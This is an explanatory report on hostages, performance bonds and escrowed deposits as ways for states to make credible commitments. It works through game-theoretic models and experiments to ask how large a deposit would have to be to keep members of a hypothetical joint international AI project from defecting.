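# Hostages, bonds and escrowed deposits as commitments between states, and whether they could hold a joint AI project together

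## What are hostages, bonds and escrowed deposits, and why would states use them?

Hostages, performance bonds and escrowed deposits are ways to make a promise believable. The party making the promise puts up something it values, such as a person, territory, money or equipment, and loses it if it breaks its word. Ancient and medieval rulers secured treaties by handing over hostages, often the sons of noble families. Today, construction companies post bonds to guarantee they will finish a bridge, and tenants leave deposits with landlords. The economist Oliver Williamson used the word "hostage" for similar arrangements between firms, and other writers have proposed that governments back their treaty promises with deposits.

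Governments might want such a device if they built advanced AI together. Each would put money, chips and people into a shared project, and each could later decide it would do better alone and leave with whatever the project had produced.

### The commitment problem

Suppose two states share a river. The downstream state needs water in summer, and the upstream state has a valley where a dam could store it. They agree to split the cost of a dam, which the upstream state will own, and the upstream state promises to release a fixed volume of water every summer. If both keep the agreement, each gains 3 billion dollars. Once the dam is built, however, the upstream state could keep the water for its own farms and gain 5 billion instead. The downstream state would then have paid for half the dam and got nothing in return, leaving it 2 billion worse off than if it had never signed.

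The upstream state may be sincere when it signs, but its promise concerns what it will do years later, when the downstream state has already paid and the upstream state's own interest has changed. Inside one country, a court could order it to pay damages and send officers to seize its property. Between states there is little such enforcement. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only where both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no officers to enforce its rulings. The downstream state can foresee this, so it keeps its money and nobody builds the dam. Both states forgo 3 billion dollars because one of them cannot bind itself, which is known as the commitment problem. A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because keeping it will be in the promiser's interest when the time comes.

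Game theorists describe this situation as a trust game. The first player decides whether to trust the second. If it doesn't, each player gets P, the payoff without a deal. If it does, the second player can honour the trust, which gives both players R, or exploit it, which gives the second player T and leaves the first with less than P. The letters come from the prisoner's dilemma, where they stand for temptation (T), reward (R) and punishment (P). In the river example, T is 5, R is 3 and P is 0.

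The problem arises whenever T is greater than R and R is greater than P. To solve the game, one starts from the end. A player that already enjoys the other's trust compares T with R and takes T. The other player, working this out in advance, sees that trusting will leave it with less than P, and stays out. Two differences matter for everything that follows:

- **T − R** is the gain from leaving, what a state gets by breaking the bargain over and above what it gets by keeping it. For the upstream state this is 2 billion dollars.
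- **R − P** is the gain from membership, what a state gets from a bargain that holds compared with never having joined. In the example it is 3 billion dollars for each side.

A deposit lowers T, the payoff from exploiting the bargain. If the upstream state would forfeit something it values at K, exploitation brings it only T − K. To deter exploitation, K must be larger than T − R, the extra gain from exploiting rather than cooperating. The deposit is worth posting only if R − P, the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, covers the cost and risk of posting it.

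The model simplifies a project with many members, in which each government both trusts and is trusted, and T, R and P differ between governments. It also has no future after the last move, whereas real states deal with each other again and have reputations to lose. It is hard to say how much reputation would matter where AI is concerned. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considered treaties that would cap the computing power used to train AI systems. Finke argues that if the signatories could not physically halt one another's AI development, only minor material factors would bind the great powers, and they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. But a good reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, which Finke regards as uncertain. A state that expects to need nobody's cooperation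 afterwards has less reason to care what others think of it.

### Three devices and two things that resemble them

A hostage in the narrow sense goes to the party that received the promise. The upstream state might hand over a border town, or let its neighbour hold part of its gold reserve. If the water stops, the neighbour keeps the town or the gold. Equipment can also serve as a hostage. Finke mentions schemes in which the signatories of an AI treaty hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so any one of them could stop the others' development by withholding its key. Economists also use the word more loosely for anything the giver values that someone else controls, which includes a deposit.

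A performance bond brings in a guarantor, usually a bank or an insurer. The upstream state pays the guarantor a fee, and the guarantor promises to pay the downstream state a fixed sum if the water does not arrive. The downstream state holds only this promise, but it comes from a company that ordinary courts can reach. If the guarantor has to pay, it will try to recover its money from the state that defaulted, and it then faces the original problem of making a sovereign pay. A careful guarantor would therefore ask for collateral in advance, and a bond backed by full collateral is effectively a deposit.

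With an escrowed deposit, the upstream state transfers money or other assets to a third party, the custodian, which returns them if the state keeps its promise and surrenders them if it does not. The agreement has to define the trigger, which consists of the event that forfeits the deposit and a finding that the event has occurred. It also has to specify who receives the forfeited deposit, which could be the injured state, all the other members or a common fund.

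| Device | Who holds it before any breach | Who gets it on breach | Does the state hand it over beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostage | The party that received the promise | The holder, who may keep or destroy it | Yes |
| Performance bond | Nobody; a guarantor has promised to pay | The party that received the promise | No, apart from the fee and any collateral |
| Escrowed deposit | A custodian | Whoever the agreement names | Yes |
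| Fine | The state that made the promise | Whoever the agreement names, if the state pays | No |
| Sunk contribution | Nobody; the project has spent it | Nobody | Yes, and it never comes back |

The giver's risk depends partly on who holds the asset. A neighbour holding the gold may find a pretext for keeping it even though the water has flowed every summer, a risk known as the expropriation hazard. A neutral custodian reduces this risk, but a party that stands to receive the money still has a motive to allege a breach.

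A fine and a deposit of the same size cost a state that breaks its word the same amount, but they differ in who has to act after the breach. The other parties must collect a fine from a government that has just shown it is willing to break the treaty, and that could also break its promise to pay. With a deposit, the government has already handed over the money and would have to find a way to get it back.

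A sunk contribution has the opposite defect. Paying half of the building costs may show that the downstream state is serious, but the money is gone whether the state keeps the agreement or walks away, so it doesn't affect the comparison between T and R. Similarly, a member of a large joint venture is held only by what it would still lose by leaving, such as future dividends, access or shares in the venture, even if the billions it has already spent make it look committed. If the rules cancel the shares of a member that breaks the treaty, those shares act as a deposit.

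### The joint AI project

This report's running example is a hypothetical project in which several states jointly develop frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) under a treaty. Members would contribute money, advanced chips, electricity, sites for data centres and researchers. They might also give up the right to run rival programmes. In return they would get use of the resulting systems, a share of any income and a vote on how the project builds and releases them.

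The most detailed public sketch of such a treaty is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that agree not to train frontier models, and the project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two thirds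 of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

A member could leave such a project by lawful withdrawal or by defection. Lawful withdrawal follows the treaty's procedure, usually a period of notice. Defection means breaking the treaty, or leaving with capability the state has no right to. In Forethought's example of defection, the United States takes full control of the data centres, half of which are on American soil, once the project has created AGI. A smaller member might instead copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, and continue the work at home.

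Forethought proposes technical safeguards against this danger. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the engineering allows it, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. In the trust game, these measures lower T because a defector would be left with disabled data centres and weights it couldn't decrypt. A deposit lowers T because the defector would forfeit it, and would matter most if the switches or the encryption failed.

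In practice, withdrawal can be hard to distinguish from defection. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states generally cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Many treaties therefore include an exit clause, and governments then argue over whether a particular departure satisfied it. Finke cites North Korea, whose departure from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the United Nations does not recognise as legitimate. If North Korea had posted a deposit, the custodian would have had to decide whether the departure was legitimate.

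If a joint project had a short notice period for withdrawal, a member could also collect its deposit and leave soon after a breakthrough, with researchers who remember how they did it. For a treaty limiting AI, Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and a signatory that saw an outsider starting to build would want to be free in time to respond. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. The drafters of a joint project could make members forfeit their deposits on lawful withdrawal as well. But governments like to keep a way out of their treaties, and Finke expects that they are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little sovereignty.

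### What exists at the end of 2026

Most public discussion of joint AI projects uses the label "CERN for AI". CERN, the European physics laboratory, was set up in 1954 to pool expertise and resources for fundamental research on a scale that no single country could afford, according to Chatham House. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage uses the label for a single civilian effort that would combine the resources of many countries and companies. Other writers use it for narrower plans, and some propose joint development without using the label.

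*Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes a European institution for trustworthy AI. Its first members would be the states of the EU and the European Economic Area, with trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. CFG estimates that it would cost 30 to 35 billion euros over the first three years. The institution would work alongside private AI companies, which would continue building their own systems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. It would start with a pilot, later absorb the remaining frontier projects, and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Access to scarce AI chips would be a key incentive to join. Forethought proposes the most exclusive arrangement, in which the project's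 members would ban all other frontier training from the start. Its model is Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that built the first global satellite communications network.

Intelsat began under interim terms. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, negotiations for its definitive agreements opened in 1969, and the agreements took effect in 1973. The paper's plan for an AGI project also starts with interim terms, with a permanent settlement due within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The members might then be renegotiating just when they had the most to gain from leaving.

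For setting a deposit, the most important difference between these plans is how much a departing member could take that it could not get elsewhere. In CFG's version, companies outside the institution would have comparable or better systems, so a state that left would gain little by copying the shared ones. Under a monopoly like the one Forethought wants, the project's models would be more capable than any others, so T could be enormous.

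No joint project on that scale exists. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a research laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment. It resembles the non-profit frontier laboratory that, according to CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, France, Germany and the Commission had planned to launch in the first quarter of the year. Private partners have committed 800 million euros over five years, as Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that work is expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027, with initial funding of more than 1 billion euros. That is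 about a thirtieth of what CFG thought a European project would need in its first three years. For now EFAI's members have little reason to defect, because the laboratory has not opened and has no model for them to take.

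## How does a hostage make a promise believable in Williamson's theory?

### Schelling's kidnapper

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would happily promise to stay silent, and both men would be better off if the kidnapper could believe him. But the prisoner has no reason to keep his word once he is free. Schelling's solution is for the prisoner to give the kidnapper power over him. The prisoner can confess to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has never done such a thing, do one while the kidnapper watches. He then has a reason to keep quiet, and the kidnapper can let him go.

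The prisoner gains by making himself vulnerable. Schelling compares this to a company's legal right to be sued, which helps the company borrow money, because nobody would lend to a firm that could ignore its debts. Governments can often ignore their promises to each other in the same way.

Schelling mentions hostages only in a footnote about their exchange in an earlier age. He gives more space to dividing a promise into small steps. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does too, whoever pays first may be cheated. If they pay in small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment, and each can stop as soon as the other does. This works as long as no single step is worth cheating over. In a joint AI project, a member that could copy a finished model all at once might not care much about losing the later instalments.

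### Williamson's buyer and supplier

Oliver Williamson, who cites Schelling's footnote, built a theory of hostages in trade between companies. He published it in a 1983 article, *Credible Commitments*, and expanded it in two chapters of *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). He thought modern firms used the economic equivalent of hostages all the time, and that regulators who failed to notice this had repeatedly mistaken useful contracts for attempts at monopoly.

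In Williamson's model, a supplier can make a product with general-purpose or specialised equipment. General-purpose equipment is expensive to run, but the supplier can use it for other work if the buyer disappears. Specialised equipment makes the product more cheaply, but the supplier can't recover the money spent on it. The buyer learns how much the product is worth to it only after it has placed an order and the supplier has installed the equipment. The buyer can then take delivery or cancel.

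The following example uses invented numbers that fit Williamson's equations. Suppose the product may turn out to be worth anything from nothing to $100,000 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. With general-purpose equipment, it costs $45,000 to make, and the supplier avoids the whole cost if the buyer cancels. With specialised equipment, the supplier spends $15,000 at the start, which it can't get back, and another $20,000 if it goes on to make the product. The total is $35,000, which is $10,000 less than with general-purpose equipment. Many suppliers compete for the order, so the price settles where the supplier expects to break even.

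Without a hostage, a supplier with specialised equipment has to charge $50,000. The buyer cancels whenever the product is worth less than that to it, which is half the time. When the buyer doesn't cancel, the supplier earns $30,000 above its running costs. That averages $15,000 per order, just enough to pay for the equipment. But the buyer can get the product for $45,000 from a supplier with general-purpose equipment, so it goes there, and nobody installs the cheaper, specialised technology.

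Now suppose the buyer hands over a $15,000 deposit, which it gets back if it takes delivery and loses if it cancels. The supplier can then cut its price to $35,000. It recovers the cost of the equipment either way, because it earns $15,000 above its running costs if the buyer accepts the product and keeps the deposit if the buyer cancels. The buyer has to choose between paying $35,000 for the product and losing the deposit, so it takes delivery whenever the product is worth more than $20,000 to it. Finishing the job also costs the supplier $20,000, so the buyer cancels only when the product isn't worth making.

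| Arrangement | Price on delivery | Buyer cancels if the product is worth less than | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose equipment, no hostage | $45,000 | $45,000 | $15,125 |
| Specialised equipment, no hostage | $50,000 | $50,000 | $12,500 |
| Specialised equipment, $15,000 hostage | $35,000 | $20,000 | $17,000 |

The supplier breaks even in all three cases, so the whole benefit of the hostage goes to the buyer that posted it. Williamson therefore rejects the idea that hostages are just what the strong extort from the weak. He imagines shopkeepers who have each bought the right to use a brand in their own town. They discover that travellers judge the whole chain by its worst shop, so each owner can save money by cutting corners while the others share the damage. He argues that the shopkeepers would hire an inspector and each post a hostage, even though nobody could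 force them to. Governments in a joint AI project might ask one another for deposits for the same reason.

In a joint AI project, the general-purpose option would be a loose partnership in which members kept their chips and researchers at home and could use them for something else if the partnership failed. The specialised option would be a single shared laboratory that replaced the members' national programmes. Members that didn't trust each other would tend to choose the loose partnership, even if the shared laboratory would achieve more with the same money.

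Williamson calls the buyer's hostage a credible commitment, as distinct from a credible threat. Both usually involve an investment that is hard to reverse. A company uses commitments to support trade with a partner and threats to gain an advantage over a rival, for instance by building extra capacity to deter a new competitor. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), Williamson mentions nuclear deterrence as a use of threats between states. He also recognised that alliances blur the distinction, because suppliers might bind themselves to each other to squeeze their customers. Deposits that held several governments together in an AI project would be commitments among the members, but a government outside the project might well see them as a threat.

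A hostage can also help before anyone signs. If a supplier can't tell reliable buyers from unreliable ones, it can ask for a hostage and see who agrees. A reliable buyer doesn't expect to lose the hostage, while an unreliable buyer does and may go elsewhere. Williamson calls this "screening", and he uses "bonding" for the hostage's effect on a buyer that has already signed. Screening would help less between states, because much of the danger comes from changes after they sign, such as a new government or a breakthrough in the project.

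### The expropriation hazard

Williamson saw three problems with using money as a hostage, although it seems ideal because the supplier receives exactly what the buyer gives up. The supplier might provoke the buyer into cancelling, for example by withholding information or cooperating as little as the contract allows, and then keep the money. It might also claim to have installed $15,000 of specialised equipment when it had installed much less, and use a technicality to collect the full amount. Since no contract covers everything that might happen, the two sides will also have to renegotiate at some point while one of them holds the other's money.

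This is the expropriation hazard, which Williamson thought especially serious if the supplier could use its equipment to take over the buyer's own business. The members of an AI project might be in a similar position. If the others could carry on well without one member, they could accuse it of a breach, keep its deposit and divide its share of the project.

One remedy is to offer something that the giver values highly but the holder has little use for. Williamson imagines a king who loves his two daughters equally and must send one as a hostage. He should send the ugly one, because the other side will be less tempted to keep her. The example is dated, but the same reasoning applies to a document or a piece of equipment that only its owner can use.

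The king's trick works for screening, where all that matters is whether he is willing to part with a daughter, but it makes bonding more expensive. Suppose the buyer in the earlier example posts something worth $15,000 to itself and nothing to the supplier. The supplier then gets no compensation if the buyer cancels, so it has to charge $40,000 instead of $35,000. The buyer's average gain drops from $17,000 to $13,125, which is less than it would get from general-purpose equipment. Part of the loss is waste, because each cancellation destroys something the buyer valued and benefits nobody.

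This matters less for a promise that nobody should ever break. Williamson's buyer ought to cancel when the product isn't worth making, but the other members of an AI project would never want one of them to leave with the model. If the hostage is valuable enough to prevent that, nobody loses it, so nothing is wasted. Lawful withdrawal is different, since a member may have good reasons to leave. Morrison (1994), in *Efficient Breach of International Agreements*, warns that a very valuable hostage can keep a state in an agreement even when the benefits of leaving exceed the harm to its partners.

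In *The Hostage Problem*, the economist David Friedman shows why money is awkward when no court can enforce a contract. A buyer agrees to buy 100 bushels of rice at $10 a bushel, for delivery in a month. If someone else offers the seller $12 a bushel, he can gain $200 by breaking the agreement. If the buyer finds rice elsewhere for $8, she can save $200 by refusing delivery.

A deposit discourages the person who pays it from backing out, but it gives the person who receives it a reason to do so. Suppose the buyer pays a $300 deposit. She would now lose more by refusing the rice than she would save. But the seller could keep the $300 and sell the rice to another customer, which would leave him better off even if the price hadn't changed. If the seller instead gives the buyer $300, to be returned when he delivers, he has a reason to deliver, but she can refuse the rice and keep his money.

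In Friedman's solution, the buyer sends her eldest son to stay with the seller until she has accepted the rice and paid for it. She wants her son back, and the seller has no use for him. But this doesn't make the seller any more reliable. If someone else offers $12 a bushel, he still gains $200 by breaking the agreement, so he would have to send a hostage of his own to prevent that.

A hostage can be worth something to its holder even if the holder has no use for it. The seller could refuse to return the boy until his mother paid a ransom, and the boy would then be worth whatever she could pay. *Money transfers versus hostages as guarantors of contractual performance*, a theoretical paper, concludes that a hostage has no advantage over a money bond unless something else supports the arrangement, such as a court or the holder's wish to protect its reputation. If that is right, Williamson's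 remedy is weakest among parties that have no court.

The holder must also be willing to carry out the threat. Morrison, who applies the legal scholar Anthony Kronman's work on self-enforcing agreements to treaties, points out that an injured party would usually rather accept a small payment than destroy a hostage and get nothing. Money mostly avoids this problem because the injured party gains by keeping it. A designer therefore has to choose between a hostage that the holder may seize without cause and one that it may not bother to seize when it should. This is one argument for using a custodian who cannot keep the asset.

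The holder may also misjudge how much the hostage is worth to the giver. In a Norse myth that Friedman retells, the gods want to tie up the wolf Fenrir, who agrees only if the god Tyr puts a hand in his mouth. The gods care more about keeping Fenrir tied up than about saving Tyr's hand, so they leave him bound and Tyr loses it. In the twelfth century, King Stephen of England also overestimated how much a baron valued his hostage son, and then couldn't bring himself to kill the boy.

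### Reciprocal hostages

Another way to limit the expropriation hazard is for both sides to have something at stake. In Williamson's version, two firms supply each other, and each builds equipment that is worth little except for serving the other. If one stops buying, the other stops too, and both are left with idle equipment, so neither has to hand anything over as a hostage.

In a version of Williamson's own example, a product costs $1 to make and sells to the buyer for $2. Demand then falls, so the buyer can resell it for only $1.90. The buyer refuses delivery to avoid losing 10 cents, even though the product is still worth 90 cents more than it costs to make. If each firm buys from the other on these terms, and refusing one delivery ends both sales, the buyer accepts delivery because it loses 10 cents on what it buys but earns $1 on what it sells. If the resale price fell to zero, both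 firms would stop trading, as they should.

Williamson found a real case in the Canadian oil industry, where Imperial supplied Shell with petroleum products in the Maritime provinces and Shell supplied Imperial in Montreal. Canadian investigators regarded such exchanges as a way for the large oil companies to restrict competition. They cited a document in which Gulf said newcomers could join once they had paid their "ante", meaning investment in refineries and distribution. Williamson interpreted the ante as a hostage, since a company with its own refinery had something to lose if the exchanges broke down. He accepted that the exchanges could both make trade more efficient and keep competitors out.

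The balance between Imperial and Shell didn't last. They signed their agreement in 1963, and by 1972 Imperial was complaining that Shell was growing too fast in the Maritimes. Imperial renewed the agreement only with a price penalty if Shell expanded faster than normal, and it restricted Shell's purchases from other suppliers. In Williamson's reading, rules like these can keep two firms equally dependent on each other, because a firm that grows large enough can build its own plant and stop exchanging.

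Members of a joint AI project could become unequally exposed in the same way. A country whose own AI industry grew much faster than the others' would lose less if the project collapsed. Some members would be more exposed from the start, as America's partners would be in Forethought's plan, which puts half the data centres on American soil. Limits on national AI programmes might preserve the balance for longer, but they would make membership less attractive to the countries with the most promising programmes.

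### From firms to states

States have long had to make promises without a court to enforce them. In his Nobel lecture, Williamson mentions Mesopotamian tablets from about 1750 BC in which a ruler promises to send troops to an ally and curses himself if he fails, including with the curse that another man should rule his country. Williamson presumes that the parties had no better way to secure the promise.

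Williamson's model contains no court, but he thinks companies need one. They settle most disputes between themselves, but each knows that the other could sue over an outrageous abuse, which limits what either can threaten. States have much less of this protection, which affects some parts of his argument more than others.

A government that has already handed over its deposit has a reason to keep its word even if there is no court to enforce the promise. Reciprocal hostages that stay at home are also fairly robust, because each side can stop cooperating when the other stops.

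The expropriation hazard is a bigger obstacle for states than for Williamson's companies because getting a hostage back is much harder without a court. In the model, the supplier always returns the buyer's money on delivery. Real firms can usually rely on a judge to enforce this, but a state that holds another's deposit can allege a breach and keep the money.

Firms can also adjust their prices for such risks. Morrison observes that states seldom can, because most treaties exchange obligations rather than money. He finds it hard to imagine Germany paying Russia $25 billion to cover the risk that Germany might break a trade agreement. A joint AI project could make this kind of bargain more easily, because it would have equity and perhaps income to divide. It could offer a larger share to a member that posted a larger deposit.

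A breach is also easier to recognise in Williamson's model than in a joint AI project, because a buyer either takes delivery or doesn't. Schelling notes that when people can't observe whether someone has kept a promise, they may have to tie the promise to something they can see. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so the other members may not notice it. They might therefore have to make forfeiture depend on something visible, such as an undeclared data centre.

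Another difficulty is that whoever would collect the forfeit may give it up in exchange for something else. In Schelling's example, a man buying a house bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000, so that the seller will believe he can't go higher. The seller can undo this by paying the third party a smaller sum to call off the bet. Similarly, a government that had left an AI project could offer its former partners access to the model it took if they returned its deposit. If they were likely to accept, the deposit would do little to deter the government from leaving.

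Williamson's argument also depends on the product's value staying within limits that the buyer and supplier know, even though they don't know exactly what it will be. They can set the hostage equal to the money the supplier can't recover, which works because a buyer that cancels gets nothing. But a state that left an AI project might take the model with it, and its gain from leaving might grow enormously between signing the treaty and deciding whether to stay.

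## How large must a deposit be, and when is it too large to post?

### The lower limit

Williamson's supplier needed a hostage as large as the money it couldn't recover. A state's deposit has to be worth more to it than its gain from leaving, so K > T − R, where K is the deposit's value to the state, T is its payoff from leaving and R is its payoff from staying. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, derives this condition by adding one move to the trust game. The second player can post a hostage, and the first player sees whether it has done so before deciding whether to trust it. The second player loses the hostage only if it exploits that trust.

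In the river example, the upstream state gets 5 billion dollars by keeping the water and 3 billion by releasing it. Suppose it first posts a deposit of 2.5 billion, which it forfeits if it keeps the water. Keeping the water would then leave it with 2.5 billion, so it releases the water. The downstream state can foresee this, so it pays for its half of the dam. The upstream state is willing to post the deposit because there would be no dam without it. A deposit of 1.5 billion would be too small, because keeping the water would still bring 3.5 billion, more than the 3 billion from releasing it.

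If a state would also lose some trade or reputation by breaking the agreement, T is lower and the deposit has to cover only the remaining temptation. Raub sees hostages as most useful where the prospect of future dealings is too weak to keep people honest, for instance when someone has a "golden opportunity" to cheat. A breakthrough in a joint AI project could be such an opportunity.

Bracht and Feltovich (2007), in *Efficiency in the trust game*, tested the condition on 288 people, mostly students at two English universities. An investor could keep 2 points or invest them with a partner. The experimenters quadrupled any investment to 8 points, which the partner either split equally or kept, so the gain from cheating was 4 points. In some sessions, the partner could first put 3 or 6 points into escrow, and lost them if he kept all 8 points. The investor didn't receive the forfeited points.

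| Deposit chosen by the partner | Investors who invested | Partners who then split the money |
|---|---|---|
| None possible | 40% | 41% |
| 3 points, the most allowed | 59% | 39% |
| 6 points | 92% | 97% |

Only the 6-point deposit exceeded the gain from cheating, and no other deposit made partners reliable. Partners who could choose it did so 76 per cent of the time. It worked about as well when a computer imposed it, with every investor investing and 95 per cent of partners splitting.

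The 3-point deposit led more people to invest but didn't make their partners any more honest. Investing paid off only if at least half the partners split the money, so these investors lost on average. A deposit that is too small can therefore be worse than none. In an AI project, such a deposit might lead members to share model weights they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

The stakes were only a few pounds, and the computer always took the deposit from a partner who cheated and never from one who didn't. A custodian holding a state's deposit could fail to take it after the state cheated, or take it when the state had complied.

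### Why a deposit can be too large

In the basic game, a player that keeps its word always gets the hostage back, and posting it costs nothing. The upstream state would therefore be as willing to deposit 2 trillion dollars as 2.5 billion. Raub finds this implausible. For example, employers sometimes make staff who leave early repay part of their training costs, but they don't usually ask for enormous sums.

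Raub (2004) developed a more realistic model in which things can go wrong even though nobody has cheated. For example, an employer might train a new employee who then falls ill, so the employer loses its investment just as it would if the employee had left for a better job. In this model, the employee loses the hostage in both cases. Posting a hostage also has drawbacks, such as lawyers' fees, losing the use of the asset, and having less freedom to respond when circumstances change.

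A loyal player must now weigh the risk of losing the hostage against R − P, the gain from being trusted. The larger the hostage, the more the player expects to lose, and at some point it would be better off without the deal, which sets an upper limit on K. Raub's model has no such limit if a loyal player can never lose the hostage, although the costs of posting it must still be low enough for the deal to be worthwhile.

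Members of a joint AI project would have reason to worry about such accidents. If criminals stole the model's weights from a data centre in one member's territory, the other members might be unable to tell whether that member's government had helped, and the government could lose its deposit even if it had not.

### The two limits together

A simpler model, which is only an illustration, puts both limits in the same terms. It uses three new quantities:

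- **q** is the chance that a state that defects loses its deposit.
- **e** is the chance that a loyal member loses its deposit wrongly.
- **c** is the carrying cost, as a share of the deposit.

A member that stays gets R, minus an expected loss of eK from wrongful forfeiture and a carrying cost of cK. A member that defects gets T, minus an expected loss of qK and the same carrying cost. The carrying cost cancels out when the state compares the two, so staying is at least as good as defecting if

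K ≥ (T − R) / (q − e)

The same state would get P if it never joined. Joining is worthwhile if R − eK − cK is at least P, which means that

K ≤ (R − P) / (e + c)

Suppose membership is worth 100 billion dollars to a state, so R − P is 100. A defector has an 80 per cent chance of losing its deposit, a loyal member has a 5 per cent chance, and the carrying cost is 3 per cent. The largest deposit the state would accept is 100 divided by 0.08 (the loyal member's risk plus the carrying cost), or 1,250 billion. If the state could gain 60 billion by leaving, the smallest deposit that would deter it is 60 divided by 0.75 (the difference between the two risks), or 80 billion. Any deposit between 80 and 1,250 billion would work.

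The state would prefer a deposit near the bottom of this range. At 80 billion, it expects to lose 6.4 billion of its 100 billion gain to errors and carrying costs, while at 1,250 billion it expects to lose all of it. But nobody knows exactly how much a member could gain by leaving, so the members may want a safety margin. Each extra 100 billion of deposit costs a loyal member 8 billion on average and offsets a further 75 billion of gain from leaving. A deposit of 500 billion would therefore cost a loyal member 40 billion on average and deter it from leaving as long as it stood to gain less than 375 billion by doing so.

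If the state could gain 1,000 billion by leaving, the smallest deposit that would deter it would be 1,333 billion. That is more than the 1,250 billion it would accept, so no deposit would work. With these figures, a deposit can work only if the gain from leaving is no more than about 938 billion.

The table shows how changing one quantity could make a deposit possible again. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the gain from leaving is 1,000 in the two middle columns.

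| Change | Smallest deposit that deters | Largest deposit the state accepts | Largest gain from leaving that any acceptable deposit can deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,333 | 1,250 | 938 |
| Better detection (q rises from 0.8 to 0.95) | 1,111 | 1,250 | 1,125 |
| Fewer errors (e falls from 0.05 to 0.02) | 1,282 | 2,000 | 1,560 |
| Cheaper deposits (c falls from 0.03 to 0.01) | 1,333 | 1,667 | 1,250 |
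| More valuable membership (R − P rises from 100 to 200) | 1,333 | 2,500 | 1,875 |

Better detection reduces the minimum deposit, but not by much when defectors already lose their deposits 80 per cent of the time. Even certain detection would lower it only to 1,053 billion. Fewer errors make loyal members willing to accept a larger deposit and slightly reduce the minimum, because staying becomes safer compared with leaving.

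Membership can become more valuable in two ways. If the project treats outsiders worse, such as by denying them access to its systems, P falls and the temptation to leave stays the same. If it gives its members more, R rises, which also makes leaving less attractive unless a defector could take the extra benefit with it. Raising R by 100 billion while T stays the same would reduce the smallest sufficient deposit from 1,333 to 1,200 billion.

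It may be hard to improve detection without making more errors. A custodian that acted on weaker evidence would catch more defectors but also punish more loyal members. Suppose q rose from 0.8 to 0.9 and e from 0.05 to 0.15. The smallest sufficient deposit would still be 1,333 billion, because the difference between q and e would be the same, but the largest acceptable one would fall from 1,250 billion to 556 billion. If q and e were equal, no deposit would deter anyone, since a state would be as likely to lose its money by staying as by leaving. If the treaty refunds the deposit on lawful withdrawal, q is zero for a state that leaves that way.

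The deposit's costs and the benefits of membership must also be measured over the same period. If the 100 billion is the gain from ten years of membership and the carrying cost is 3 per cent a year, c is about 0.3. Even if the chance of an error over the ten years is only 5 per cent, the largest acceptable deposit falls to 286 billion. A deposit of that size could deter a state from leaving only if the state stood to gain no more than 214 billion by doing so.

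The model also assumes that a 5 per cent chance of losing 1,250 billion dollars is no worse than a certain loss of 62.5 billion. Most finance ministers would probably disagree, so the upper limit on a deposit is likely to be lower in practice, even for governments that could raise the money.

The two limits give a rough test. Since q − e can't be more than 1, an acceptable deposit can deter defection only if e + c is no larger than (R − P)/(T − R). If the gain from leaving were a hundred times the gain from membership, the expected loss from wrongful forfeiture and the carrying cost together couldn't exceed 1 per cent of the deposit, even with perfect detection.

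### Compensating the injured party

The upstream state loses the same amount whether the custodian gives its deposit to the downstream state or destroys it, but the downstream state cares which happens. In Raub's extended model, how much this matters depends on how often accidents happen. A large enough deposit stops the upstream state from cheating, so the downstream state has little need for compensation on that account. But a deposit can't prevent accidents, such as an earthquake destroying the dam. If accidents are likely, the downstream state may refuse to take part unless it receives something when they happen.

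Raub reports that compensation strongly increased trust and cooperation in laboratory experiments with the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, run by him and Gideon Keren and by Chris Snijders and Vincent Buskens. He suggests testing whether the effect grows as accidents become more likely, as his model predicts.

A payment can also increase trust without making anyone more trustworthy. *Does giving a deposit increase trust and trustworthiness?* (Servátka, Tucker and Vadovič, 2009) reports an experiment with 206 people in New Zealand. Two players started with $10 each. The first could send any whole number of dollars to the second, the experimenters tripled the amount, and the second decided how much to return. In one version, the second player could begin by giving the first all of his $10. The researchers call this a deposit, but the first player kept it whatever happened, so it couldn't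 deter the second from cheating.

Of the 34 second players who had this option, 26 used it. First players sent an average of $7.31 when their partners used it and $3.75 when their partners kept the $10.

A player who has received $10 is richer, which might itself make her more generous. To test this, the researchers ran a version in which the first player started with $20 and the second with nothing. These first players sent an average of $4.73, significantly less than the $7.31 that first players sent after receiving a deposit.

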